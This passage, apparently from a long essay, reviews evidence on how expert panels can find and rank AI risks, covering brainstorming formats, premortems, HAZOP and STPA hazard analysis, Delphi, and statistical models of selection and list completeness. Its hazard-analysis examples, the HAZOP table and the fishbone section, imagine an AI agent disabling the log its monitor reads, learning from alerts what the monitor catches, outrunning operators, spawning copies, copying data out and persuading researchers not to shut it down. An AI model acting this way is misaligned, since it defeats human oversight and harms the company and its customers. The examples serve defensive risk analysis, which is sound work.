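An earlier version of the paper also reached the opposite conclusion about the best ideas. The January 2008 working paper, which had the same title, reported that teams produced both the very best idea and the very worst, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*. Girotra told the magazine that "for the very best idea, you need to have a pure brainstorming group". By June 2009, Girotra and colleagues had revised the paper and reported that hybrid groups produced the best ideas.

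All the versions report that hybrid groups had more ideas and higher average quality, so these results deserve more confidence than those on how widely quality varied. The magazine reported that quality varied much more in teams, while the published paper found no clear difference.

The experiment also had no condition in which people worked alone throughout. Girotra and colleagues explained that members of an organisation have to coordinate at some point, so they compared two ways of doing so. That comparison makes sense for a business, but it doesn't show whether the 20 minutes together added anything. Four people working alone for the full half hour might have produced even more ideas. The study gives the specialists good reason to start alone, but much less evidence about how long to keep working that way.

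### Going back and forth

A hybrid session switches once, from private work to group work. *Asynchronous Brainstorming in an Industrial Setting* (Paulus, Korde and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments with other sequences at a technology company. Employees worked entirely in writing on the question of how to make a team excellent. In the first experiment, some wrote alone and then passed slips around a group, while others did the reverse. Those who began in the group did better.

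The Association for Psychological Science's *There's a Better Way to Brainstorm* reports a 37% advantage for starting in a group among 57 employees, which was not statistically significant. Commenting on the figure, the researchers said that groups can outperform individuals who use the same method, which suggests that it compares only the first stage. Whether or not it does, the figure is weak evidence that the order matters.

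This is consistent with the advice to start alone, which is meant to solve the problem of people waiting to speak, a problem writing groups don't have. When the private stage comes second, people can also use it to follow up on what they have read. Paulus and colleagues think a solitary session after a group one has considerable value for this reason, but they say nobody yet knows the best balance between the two.

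In the second experiment, some employees shared slips throughout. Others alternated between eight minutes of writing alone and three minutes of reading the group's ideas, and produced 71% more ideas per person per minute. The Association for Psychological Science gives this as the rate during the idea generation sessions. If that excludes the reading time, the advantage over the whole session was about 24%, because people wrote for only eight minutes in every eleven. Korde and Paulus (2017) later ran three experiments that compared alternation with purely individual and purely group work. According to the abstract, quoted in Utley's *Alternate Solo & Team*, alternating produced the most ideas. This result is therefore better evidence on the question Girotra and colleagues left open, although it concerns the number of ideas and not their quality.

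Reading takes time, which limits how many people can usefully alternate between writing and reading. If each of the twelve specialists wrote five risks in eight minutes, each would then have three minutes to read 55 risks from the others, or about three seconds per risk. At three tables of four, each specialist would have only 15 to read, or 12 seconds per risk. They could change tables between rounds so that the ideas spread.

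### When other people's ideas help

In *Group Creativity*, a review of the field, Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020) conclude that groups stop losing ideas when members don't have to take turns, and that sharing ideas in writing or by computer can be stimulating. An idea should help most when it comes from an area the reader has not considered. A computer security specialist who has spent ten minutes on hacking will probably gain more from a note about elections than from another about hacking.

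Participants also have to pay attention to each other's ideas. Paulus and colleagues point out that people using electronic systems can usually ignore what others type, and many may carry on with their own lists. A separate reading period deals with this without interrupting anyone mid-thought.

People who brainstorm together risk following one another into the same few themes. Girotra and colleagues had three judges classify each product idea in three ways, such as by type of product, sport and main benefit. An idea scored one point for each feature it shared with the idea just before it. Teams averaged 2.41 points out of 3 and hybrid groups 2.20, so ideas in teams stayed closer to the previous idea. Building on the previous idea did not increase the number of ideas or improve their quality, and in one analysis it lowered quality.

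However, that score measures resemblance, so it would miss a clever development that turned one kind of product into another. Other studies give more support to Osborn's rule about combining and improving ideas. Rietzschel and Nijstad cite a 2011 study by Kohn and colleagues in which groups that actively built on earlier ideas did better than groups that didn't. The Psychologist describes work by Kohn and colleagues with 108 students in groups of three, who sat at separate computers and suggested improvements to their university. Groups did better than people working alone when the task was to combine ideas.

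Groups may also be good at developing an idea once it has been chosen. *Beyond Idea Generation* (2016) reports an experiment on games in which participants received a single idea and worked out the details. Raters scored groups higher than nominal groups on marketability and overall quality. The groups also discussed a wider range of topics than individuals did.

When specialists follow one another's ideas, their list of AI risks covers less ground. If the first person to speak describes an engineered pandemic, the group might produce twenty variations on it and never mention the financial system. If twelve specialists write alone first, they have twelve separate starting points. They could then use their time together to work out how a risk on the list would come about, or whether two modest risks could combine into a serious one.

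## Questions that direct attention to failures

Having the twelve specialists write on their own gives them time to think, but it doesn't help them decide what to think about. A computer security specialist will probably start with cyberattacks whether she writes or talks. An organiser can change the question by forbidding solutions for a while, asking people to imagine that a plan has already failed, or taking them through a system one part at a time.

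### Discussing the problem before solving it

The psychologist Norman Maier noticed that groups start proposing solutions as soon as they start talking. Members then argue about the proposals, become attached to their own, and never reach better ones. His rule was that nobody should suggest a solution until the group has discussed the problem as thoroughly as possible. Many people in AI safety know the rule from Yudkowsky's essay *Hold Off On Proposing Solutions* (2007), which quotes a 1988 textbook by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Later posts on alignment research often link to the essay.

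In the experiment Dawes describes, people played three assembly-line workers and their foreman. The workers rotate among three jobs of different difficulty, mainly because the most capable worker, who dominates the others, hates boredom. An efficiency expert says that output could rise by 20% if they stopped rotating and the most capable worker took the hardest job and the least capable the easiest. Groups with no special instructions immediately began arguing about productivity and autonomy. Groups that had to discuss the problem first were much more likely to find a compromise that raises output by 19%, in which the two more capable workers rotate and the least capable one keeps the easiest job.

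This is decent evidence for the rule, but only for problems with objectively good solutions, and Dawes limits his claim to those. Maier knew a good answer in advance, so he could count the groups that found it. Dawes often used the rule with groups he led and thought it helped, but he admits he had no objective way to judge their solutions.

Yudkowsky also writes that the tendency gets worse as problems get harder. His example is people who decide within seconds how to build an AI that would benefit the world. He may be right, but he is generalising from people he had met, and Maier's experiment didn't vary the difficulty of the problem. He also recommends that individuals put off even thinking of an answer. In support, he cites a study in which 24 people predicted their own future choices. On average they gave the option they thought likelier a 66% chance, and 23 of them went on to choose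 it. This suggests that people make up their minds earlier than they realise, but not that they would choose better by waiting.

Maier's other work suggests that an early solution does less harm if the group keeps working on the problem. Maier and Hoffman (1960), in *Quality of First and Second Solutions in Group Problem Solving*, had groups solve a problem twice, and the second solutions tended to be better. A commenter on *Seq Rerun: Hold Off On Proposing Solutions*, a later discussion of the essay, objected that people solve complex design problems by improving early proposals. The commenter had worked for an architect whose office drew up several designs, picked the best and refined it with the client. Another reader had learned on a training course to write down early solutions, use them to examine the problem and judge them later. That seems a sensible compromise, since people can't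 easily stop solutions from occurring to them.

When specialists are listing dangers, a solution would usually be a safeguard. If one describes an AI agent stealing passwords and another replies that the company can restrict the agent's access, the group may spend the next twenty minutes on access controls. Under Maier's rule, they would note the safeguard and go back to discussing how else the theft could happen.

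### The premortem

A premortem directs people to look for the causes of a failure that they assume has already happened, whereas Maier's rule only keeps them on the problem. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) has the leader brief a team on its plan and then announce that the plan has failed spectacularly. For a few minutes everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially reasons that would normally seem impolitic. They read these out one at a time, starting with the project manager, who later uses the list to strengthen the plan.

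One of Klein's cases involved software for military planners. During the premortem, a team member who had said nothing in a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers had already built a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem gave the team member and the developers a reason to share what they already knew.

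Staff at an AI company may also know of weaknesses they hesitate to mention. But the twelve specialists would need a specific plan to examine, and "serious harm from advanced AI" is too broad. They could take a company's plan to release an AI agent to hospitals and assume that two years later the company has withdrawn it after a disaster.

Klein supports the method with one earlier study, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). He writes that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". According to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, people in the study who took an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen (roughly 13 instead of 10). Mitchell and colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their results do not support the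 word "correctly". They also attributed the gain to certainty about the event rather than to placing it in the past. A leader could therefore probably get the same effect by saying that the plan is certain to fail.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested how a premortem affects confidence in a plan. They asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five procedures. The premortem, in which students assumed that the plan had failed, lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

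Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Suppose a team gives each of ten plans an 80% chance of success, and a premortem lowers this to 60%. If six of the plans succeed, the average Brier penalty falls from 0.28 to 0.24, so the forecasts have improved. If nine succeed, the penalty rises from 0.10 to 0.18. Either way, the team hasn't learned which plans will fail. Nobody carried out the students' lockdown plan, so the experiment can't show whether their doubts were justified, or whether their solutions justified the confidence they regained.

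*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, in which a total of 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons, while others imagined doing well, imagined an unspecified outcome or did no exercise. Imagining failure reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But it also led people to blame causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather, instead of their own skill or effort, and it did not make them more likely to act to improve their results.

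The participants were individuals with personal goals, so a team reviewing a plan may behave differently. But if an AI developer's staff did the same, they would blame the imagined disaster on hackers, competitors and slow regulators, and leave out their own decision to shorten testing. The leader could guard against this by asking for at least three reasons that the company controls.

The best evidence that premortems improve foresight comes from Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which compared them with brainstorming. According to *The premortem*, Gallop randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, trained each team in one technique, and gave it 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. Premortem teams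 found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan, than brainstorming teams did.

The scenario came from a real project, so the judges could also check the lists against serious surprises that the original planners had missed. Premortem teams found more of these too. Few studies of idea generation can compare ideas with what happened, which makes this one unusually useful, but it covers only one project and about twenty teams. Klein's procedure also starts with private writing, so if Gallop's brainstorming teams only talked, some of the advantage may come from the writing. A cleaner test would have both groups write privately, with one answering "what might go wrong?" and the other "what did go wrong?"

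Teams also find risks more easily than they act on them. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed 68 people in ten teams through a year-long project. Each team listed an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Many of the reasons concerned games that were too complicated, yet few teams simplified their designs. EFCOG, a group of contractors at American nuclear facilities, is more enthusiastic in its report on 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site. But EFCOG already liked the method, so its review deserves less weight than Gallop's experiment.

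### Guide words and control loops

In a premortem, people still have to search their memories for causes of failure. Hazard analysts rely less on memory because they start from a description of the system and ask the same questions about every part of it.

Chemical engineers developed one such procedure, the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A small team divides a plant into sections and combines each quantity that matters, such as flow or temperature, with guide words like "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". This produces possible deviations from the design, such as "no flow" and "reverse flow". For each one, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and whether existing safeguards would be adequate.

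The same guide words also work for information. For example, a company might let an AI agent maintain its customer database, with monitoring software that sends alerts to a human operator who can halt the agent. The team could treat the alerts as one part of the system and work through the guide words for them.

| Guide word | Deviation | Failure it might suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No | No alert arrives | The agent switches off the log that the monitor reads |
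| More | Too many alerts | The operator starts dismissing them unread |
| Less | Too few alerts | Settings chosen for an older model miss what a new one can do |
| As well as | An alert contains something extra | It quotes text in which the agent calls its action routine |
| Part of | An alert is incomplete | It shows one step of a theft, which looks harmless alone |
| Reverse | Alerts flow the wrong way | The agent reads them and learns what the monitor catches |
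| Other than | Something else happens | The alert goes to an engineer who has left the company |
| Late | An alert is slow | The agent has finished before the operator sees it |

A group talking freely would probably think of missing and late alerts. It might not think of alerts reaching the agent, an idea that comes from taking an odd combination of words seriously. Other combinations produce nothing, and the team moves on. Checking every combination is slow, since a system with 40 such parts and eight guide words gives 320 combinations, which take 16 hours at three minutes each.

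System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, uses fewer questions and directs them at control. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. In the example, the operator controls the agent by halting or restarting it, and the alerts are the feedback. For each control action, they look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. Applied to halting the agent, these could be:

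- The operator doesn't halt the agent while it is copying customer data to an outside server.
- The operator halts it halfway through moving the database, which leaves two incomplete copies.
- The operator halts it after the data has gone.
- The operator halts it but lets it restart before anyone has found the cause.

The analysts then ask why each of these might happen. The operator may fail to halt the agent because no alert came, because she assumed a colleague was dealing with it, or because she halted the main agent but not the copies it had started. Each answer is a new candidate for the list of risks.

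*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method to AI systems that escape human control. It identifies wrong timing and wrong duration as especially hard to deal with, because AI systems can act much faster than the people controlling them. It also notes that a loss can occur when every component works properly. A team that only asked which part might break would miss such cases. If the agent can copy the data in 40 seconds, the data can be gone before the operator is alerted, even if the monitor meets its one-minute reporting target.

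*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also uses STPA, and derives requirements from the hazards it identifies. One is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. Specialists can then ask when such a requirement would no longer be met. A developer might update the model without updating the monitor, or a customer might connect the agent to a payment system that nobody considered when setting the safeguards.

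*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an existing safety argument for keeping an AI agent under control, and concluded that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. That is plausible, but anyone who re-examines a finished analysis has a good chance of finding something new, even without a special method. A fair comparison would give two teams the same system and number of hours, and tell only one to use STPA.

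These methods cover a system more evenly than free discussion, because analysts have to consider every part, including the dull ones. But they miss anything the analysts leave out of the description. A diagram of one company's agent, monitor and operator will not lead anyone to ask what happens if competitors cut their testing in response, or if thousands of companies come to depend on the same model. The analysts would first have to add competitors and customers to the diagram, which they will do only if they already suspect that those groups matter.

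### Advice and rules for AI developers

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed more than 100 methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They selected ten that might help AI developers assess catastrophic risks, some for finding risks and others for analysing or ranking them. HAZOP is not among the ten, and STPA is included only in the weakest of three categories.

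| Strength of recommendation | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Strongly recommended | Risk typologies and taxonomies, Delphi technique, risk matrices |
| Recommended | Scenario analysis, fishbone method, causal mapping, bow tie analysis |
| Encouraged | Cross-impact analysis, STPA, checklists |

The fishbone method resembles a premortem but groups causes by category. People write a failure at the head of a diagram, draw a branch for each category, and keep asking "why?" or "how might that occur?" along each branch. Koessler and Schuett suggest using it before a company tests a model that might try to avoid being shut down. One branch could cover the researchers, whom the model might persuade to leave it running. Another could cover the testing process, which may have moments when nobody is watching, such as a change of shift.

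They argue that the categories and repeated questions make people less likely to miss causes than in ordinary brainstorming, but offer no experiment to show it. They also concede that people who forget a category will miss the causes in it, that the diagram can't show feedback loops such as competition between companies, and that asking "why?" may produce little that is new on subjects people have long thought about. This last limitation is a particular problem for expert panels.

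Scenario analysis, like the Futures Wheel, instead works forward from causes to possible outcomes. A company picks a few driving forces, such as regulation and the number of competitors, combines them into several possible futures and looks for the risks in each. Koessler and Schuett recommend using several techniques together, since each has a different focus. They also say that these techniques are not enough without direct tests of what models can do.

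The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has since made some of this work an expectation. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most advanced general-purpose models, signatories must use a structured process to identify systemic risks. They first list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then analyse the nature and sources of those risks, including the model's capabilities and tendencies, and decide which are systemic.

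Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company must also develop suitably detailed scenarios for each systemic risk it identifies. The code gives examples of information sources, including incident databases, expert panels and consultation with affected communities, but lets companies choose how to generate ideas. A premortem or an STPA study could help to meet these requirements, but so could a well-documented series of ordinary meetings. The fixed list guarantees minimum coverage, though it may also lead a company to put most of its effort into the four risks it has to address anyway.

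### Playing out a scenario

Role-play may be useful for examining how rivals react to one another, since guide words and diagrams are better suited to systems whose parts don't change. In the strategy game *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies over several turns. They decide what to research, what to regulate and whom to trust, and facilitators work out the consequences.

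*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Players often fell into destabilising races, and the international agreements they negotiated were hard to sustain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

Players may learn more from breaking an agreement under pressure than from reading that agreements are fragile. The game's value for finding new risks is harder to assess. Its designers chose the roles, technologies and rewards, so frequent races may partly result from the rules. The facilitators' account also has no comparison group that spent the same hours discussing the same scenario, so it can't show whether players found more risks, or different ones, than they would have through discussion.

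Outside AI, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (Green, 2002) compared ways of predicting what the parties to six real conflicts had decided. People using unaided judgement were right 28% of the time and experts in game theory 37%. When participants acted out the roles, their decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. These conflicts had clear parties and a short list of possible outcomes, so the result may not carry over to a contest between AI companies in 2030.

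Acting out the conflict seems essential. In *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011), people who were asked only to think through what each party would do made correct forecasts about a third of the time, little better than guessing. If the specialists want to know how a rival company would respond to a new safety rule, some of them should play the rival and negotiate, because asking everyone to imagine the rival's point of view will probably add little.

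## Choosing among ideas and judging whether a list is complete

The twelve specialists might list 120 risks but have time to examine only ten. The benefit of writing alone or using guide words then depends on which ten they choose. In the experiment by Girotra and colleagues, hybrid groups lost most of their advantage in quality when they chose among their ideas.

### More good ideas, but no better choices

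*Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) tested whether groups that produce more ideas also choose better ones. Students at the University of Amsterdam, in groups of three, suggested ways to improve teaching in the psychology department. Some groups talked, while members of the others, called nominal groups, wrote in separate rooms. Each talking group then chose its four best ideas together, and each person working alone chose four from their own list. A trained rater scored every idea from 1 to 5 for originality and feasibility.

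*From Quantity to Quality* (Rietzschel, 2005), the doctoral thesis that contains the experiment, reports that nominal groups averaged 57 ideas and talking groups 27. Nominal groups also had more ideas that were above average on both scales, 13 compared with 4. But the two kinds of group chose ideas of about the same quality, and neither set was significantly better than the average idea available, so choosing at random would have worked about as well. Members of the talking groups were still more satisfied with their choices, at 7.4 out of 9 compared with 6.6.

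This was a hard test for the nominal groups because their members never saw the pooled list. Rietzschel describes two other studies in which nominal group members met to choose from their pooled list. They picked more original ideas than the talking groups did in Putman and Paulus (2003), but did no better in Faure (2004).

Attachment to their own ideas doesn't seem to explain why people choose badly. Rietzschel also gave 30 students lists that other people had written, and their choices were no better than average, whether or not they were told to look for originality and feasibility. The article *Creativity* (2020) compares the two situations directly and reports that people chose no better from other people's ideas than from their own. Careless reading doesn't seem to be the cause either. Students who first crossed out the weak ideas on their list chose no better than those who went straight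 to a favourite.

The wording of the instructions did affect which ideas people chose. Rietzschel gave 85 students the same 50 ideas and asked some for the four "best" and others for the four "most creative". The average originality of the 50 ideas was 2.18. Students asked for the most creative ideas chose ones that averaged 2.78, while those asked for the best chose ones that averaged 1.96, which is worse than chance. Rating all 50 ideas before choosing did not improve the choices.

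These students could recognise originality, since their average ratings agreed closely with those of trained raters, but they didn't value it much. By "best" they mostly meant ideas that were feasible and that they would like to see happen, and those who had to choose creative ideas were less satisfied with the result. Recordings from the 2006 experiment show that many of its groups discussed their own complaints about courses and teachers, so they too may have chosen sensibly by a standard the raters didn't use.

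Specialists asked for the "most important" risks may similarly favour familiar ones that somebody already knows how to reduce. It would probably be better to ask a more specific question, such as which risk would do the most harm if everyone ignored it. In *Discerning creativity*, Baer and Zhang propose a structured process for selecting ideas as a group, but their article is an essay and doesn't test the process. According to *A Systematic Review of Creativity Evaluation and Creativity Selection Measurement Tasks*, researchers have only recently begun to study selection and still lack shared ways of measuring it.

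### What a better choice is worth

A simple model can compare the benefit of choosing better with the benefit of having more ideas. Suppose that the true values of a group's ideas follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The group scores each idea, and its selection accuracy, *r*, is the correlation between the scores and the true values. If the scores also follow a bell curve, and *S* is an idea's score in standard deviations above or below the average, then

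value = μ + *r*σ*S* + error,

where the error has nothing to do with the score and averages zero. The group picks the idea with the highest score. Let *m*(*n*) be the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average the winning score is *m*(*n*), so the expected value of the chosen idea is

μ + *r*σ*m*(*n*).

An accuracy of 0.3 means the group picks the better of two random ideas about 60% of the time. At 0.5, it does so two-thirds of the time. The table shows the expected gain over an average idea, in units of σ.

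| Number of ideas | *m*(*n*) | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 1.08 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 1.21 |

With an accuracy of 0.3, going from 20 to 40 ideas adds only 0.09σ. Raising the accuracy to 0.5 with 20 ideas adds 0.37σ, about four times as much. The group would need more than 600 ideas to get the same gain without raising the accuracy.

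The model assumes that ideas are independent draws from one distribution, so the fortieth is as likely to be excellent as the first. Reinig and Briggs found that later ideas were less likely to be excellent. If so, doubling the number would add even less. The model also assumes that people judge ideas as accurately when the list is longer, but they will probably be less careful if they have to read 40 ideas in the time they had for 20. Finally, the bell curve may be wrong for research, where a few projects could be worth far more than all the rest. The figures in the table would then be unreliable.

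The comparison also leaves out cost. A group can write twenty more ideas in a few minutes, but it may not know how to judge them better. One option is to average the scores of several people. If each of *k* raters has accuracy *r*, and *c* is the correlation between one rater's scores and another's, the accuracy of their average is

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*).

Suppose each rater has an accuracy of 0.3 and their mistakes are unrelated. The correlation between two raters' scores, *c*, is then 0.09, and averaging four raters raises the accuracy to 0.53. If they share many of the same mistakes and *c* is 0.5, averaging four raters raises it to only 0.38, and adding more raters cannot raise it above about 0.42. The specialists should therefore score the risks separately before discussing them. Anonymous rounds of rating are one way to do this.

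### How experts score research proposals

Expert reviewers make unrelated mistakes, and they may make shared ones too. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers there and elsewhere submitted 150 short proposals on endocrine diseases. Each of 142 reviewers scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them or who else was reviewing them.

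Reviewers disagreed widely in their scores. Differences between proposals explained only 26% of the variation in scores, and how generous or harsh each reviewer was explained another 19%. Averaging across reviewers can remove much of this noise, and each proposal had about 14 reviewers.

Two other patterns are harder to remove by averaging. Reviewers whose publications were closest to a proposal's subject scored it about one point lower than the most distant reviewers. Reviewers were assigned at random, so closeness itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists give lower scores because they notice more faults. Ranking the 150 proposals using only their closest experts' scores would have moved them an average of 32 places.

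Reviewers also gave lower scores to very novel proposals. The researchers measured novelty by taking each proposal's subject keywords and counting how many pairs had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of medical research. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the penalty, and among conventional proposals a little more novelty raised the score. This finding is weaker than the one about closeness because it comes from 689 of the 2,130 scores and researchers cannot assign novelty at random. Nobody knows how good the proposals were, so the reviewers may have been right to doubt the most novel ones. But if they misunderstood unfamiliar work, adding more reviewers of the same kind would not help.

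How close a risk is to the scorer's own field could also distort the specialists' ranking. If the only biologist scores the pandemic risks while everyone else scores the rest, the pandemic risks may rank lower just because an expert in the field scored them. Having all twelve specialists score every risk would avoid this. If that takes too long, the organiser could adjust for how harshly each person scores.

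Some recent studies of AI research have compared experts' judgements with outcomes. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), language-processing researchers predicted which of two ideas would work better. The majority vote of five experts was right for 48.9% of 45 pairs, about the same as chance. Even the best expert on each topic, identified after the results were known, averaged only 60%. With so few pairs, the majority's true accuracy could easily be 10 percentage points higher or lower, but the result gives no reason to assume that experts can predict which idea will work better.

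In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned projects, some proposed by experts and some by a language model. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then judged the finished work. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model's ideas fell from 6.00 for expected effectiveness to 4.13 for actual effectiveness, while the experts' ideas barely changed, from 4.83 to 4.78. Reviewers had initially preferred the model's ideas, which turned out no better than the experts'. An organisation choosing safety projects could reduce the risk of a similar misjudgement by funding small trials of several proposals before committing to one.

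### Risks missing from the list

A funder that overlooks the second-best project may lose little, but a company that drops the most serious risk could lose a great deal. Suppose the specialists score all 120 risks for seriousness and keep the top twelve. Under the same bell-curve model, the most serious risk has only about a 30% chance of being kept if the scores have an accuracy of 0.3, and about an even chance if the accuracy is 0.5. The specialists would do better to keep the whole list and use the scores to decide what to examine first.

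They also need to know how many hazards are missing from the list. Suppose that eight people work independently and each has a 20% chance of spotting any given hazard. All eight will miss it with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so together they should find about 83% of the hazards.

That calculation treats every hazard as equally easy to spot. Suppose instead that half the hazards are well known and half are obscure, and that each person has a 38% chance of spotting each well-known hazard and a 2% chance of spotting each obscure one. The average is still 20%, but the group now finds 98% of the well-known hazards and only 15% of the obscure ones, so its overall coverage falls to 56%.

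Adding similar people raises the share of hazards found only slowly. Twelve people would find 61% of the hazards, and it would take about 54 to find 83%. If better questions raised each person's chance of spotting an obscure hazard from 2% to 10%, the original eight would find 77%. Nobody has shown that guide words or control diagrams have an effect that large, but even a smaller effect could help more than adding several people.

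Choosing people with different knowledge also helps. If eight people each have a 20% chance of spotting a hazard, the chance that at least one of them spots it is 83%. With one specialist at 90% and seven outsiders at 10% each, the average is the same, but the chance that at least one spots it rises to 95%. A panel of twelve computer security experts would lack this advantage on most subjects outside security.

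### When the ideas run out

Groups often stop when they think they have nothing left to add, but they can be wrong. In the Amsterdam experiment, groups given 30 minutes to produce ideas stopped after an average of 24 minutes. Groups given an hour to divide as they liked between producing and choosing ideas spent about 32 minutes producing them. Among people working alone, those with the flexible hour averaged 68 ideas per group of three, compared with 46 for those with the fixed half-hour. Those with the flexible hour also worked slightly faster, so the extra time explains only part of the difference, but those with the half-hour evidently had not exhausted the subject.

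A list may be incomplete even when the group really has run out of ideas. In an example with 100 hazards, half well known and half obscure, each person again has a 38% chance of listing any given well-known hazard and a 2% chance of listing any given obscure one. The eighth person would list about 20 hazards, of which 18 or 19 would already be on the list. About 44 hazards would still be missing, even though so much repetition might suggest that the list was nearly complete. After twelve people, 39 hazards would still be missing, but a thirteenth person would have roughly a 43% chance of adding nothing.

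The rate of new ideas falls because people have used up the hazards that come to mind easily. The fall is weak evidence of how many hazards remain that hardly anyone in the group would think of, and those may be just as harmful. A group that talks together may also run out of ideas because it is stuck on one theme. When new ideas become rare, the organiser should change the question or bring in people from another field, and stop only when several such changes add little. For an ordinary product or research idea, stopping earlier makes more sense, because the group's time may be better spent judging the ideas it already has.

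Capture-recapture gives a rough estimate of how many risks a list is missing. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. Two teams can do the same with risks by making separate lists and counting the overlap. The estimated total is the length of the first list times the length of the second, divided by the number of risks on both. If one team lists 40 risks, the other lists 30 and 20 appear on both lists, the estimate is 60. The combined list has 50, so about ten are missing.

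The method underestimates the total when some hazards are much harder to spot than others. If the eight people in the example split into two teams of four, each team would list about 46 of the 100 hazards, with 37 in common. The estimated total would be about 59. Since the combined list has 56, the teams would conclude that they had missed three hazards when they had missed 44. An estimator developed by the statistician Anne Chao, which uses the number of hazards named by exactly one person and the number named by exactly two, would give about 62. It's meant as a lower bound, but it is still far below the true total of 100.

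Other errors can make the estimate too low or too high. If the teams have read the same papers, their lists will overlap too much, which lowers the estimate, while deliberately dividing up the subject will make the lists overlap too little, which raises it. The estimate also depends on which entries on the two lists someone counts as the same risk.

Capture-recapture is better at showing that a list is incomplete than at showing that it is complete. If two teams of specialists working separately on the same question each list 40 risks and share only ten, the estimated total is 160, and they have good reason to keep looking. If they share 38, the estimate falls to about 42, but the teams may just think alike. The check takes little work, but the organiser has to keep the original lists, because nobody can work out the overlap from a merged list.

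## Anonymous rounds and organised disagreement

The twelve specialists can't tell from a list of 120 risks which are likely or which matter most. If they score the risks separately and average the results, nobody learns why one colleague gave a risk a 9 and another gave it a 3. If they argue about every score in a meeting, the most senior or most talkative person may decide the scores. Some procedures let experts learn from one another's reasons without the pressure to defer, and others introduce criticism into groups that agree too easily.

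### The Delphi method

The Delphi method uses repeated anonymous questionnaires, and experts see the group's answers before they revise their own. It comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and RAND dates it to the late 1940s. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the classical procedure:

1. In an open first round, panellists name the issues they think matter.
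2. The organiser merges these into one questionnaire, and panellists give a numerical estimate for each item.
3. The organiser sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the lowest and highest quarter of the answers.
4. Panellists revise their estimates. Anyone still outside the quartiles may have to give reasons, again anonymously.
5. The rounds continue until the answers settle, and the average of the final estimates becomes the group's judgement.

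Only the open first round of a Delphi study produces ideas, and researchers who test the method nearly always leave that round out. Their experiments therefore show how well Delphi panels make estimates, but give almost no evidence on whether a panel would find more risks than another kind of group.

Delphi has a fairly good record on estimates. Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), counted 12 studies in which Delphi panels did better than averaging people's separate estimates, two in which they did worse and two ties. Delphi did better than ordinary group discussion in five studies and worse in one, with two ties. In one more study, Delphi did better on general-knowledge questions but worse on forecasts.

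These counts make the evidence look more clear-cut than it is. Only five of the 12 favourable studies reported significant gains in accuracy, and two of those five may have used the same data. Most panels consisted of students, who were sometimes asked for facts such as the diameter of Jupiter. If nobody on a panel knows the answer, seeing other people's guesses can't help much. In a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow, panels of computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on other questions. A panel of AI specialists might likewise improve its estimates of software failures but worsen its estimates of election outcomes.

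Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. Of six comparisons with the nominal group technique, in which people talk between private judgements, two favoured the technique, one favoured Delphi and three showed no notable difference. Delphi's clearest advantage is that the experts never have to be in the same place.

### Agreement without accuracy

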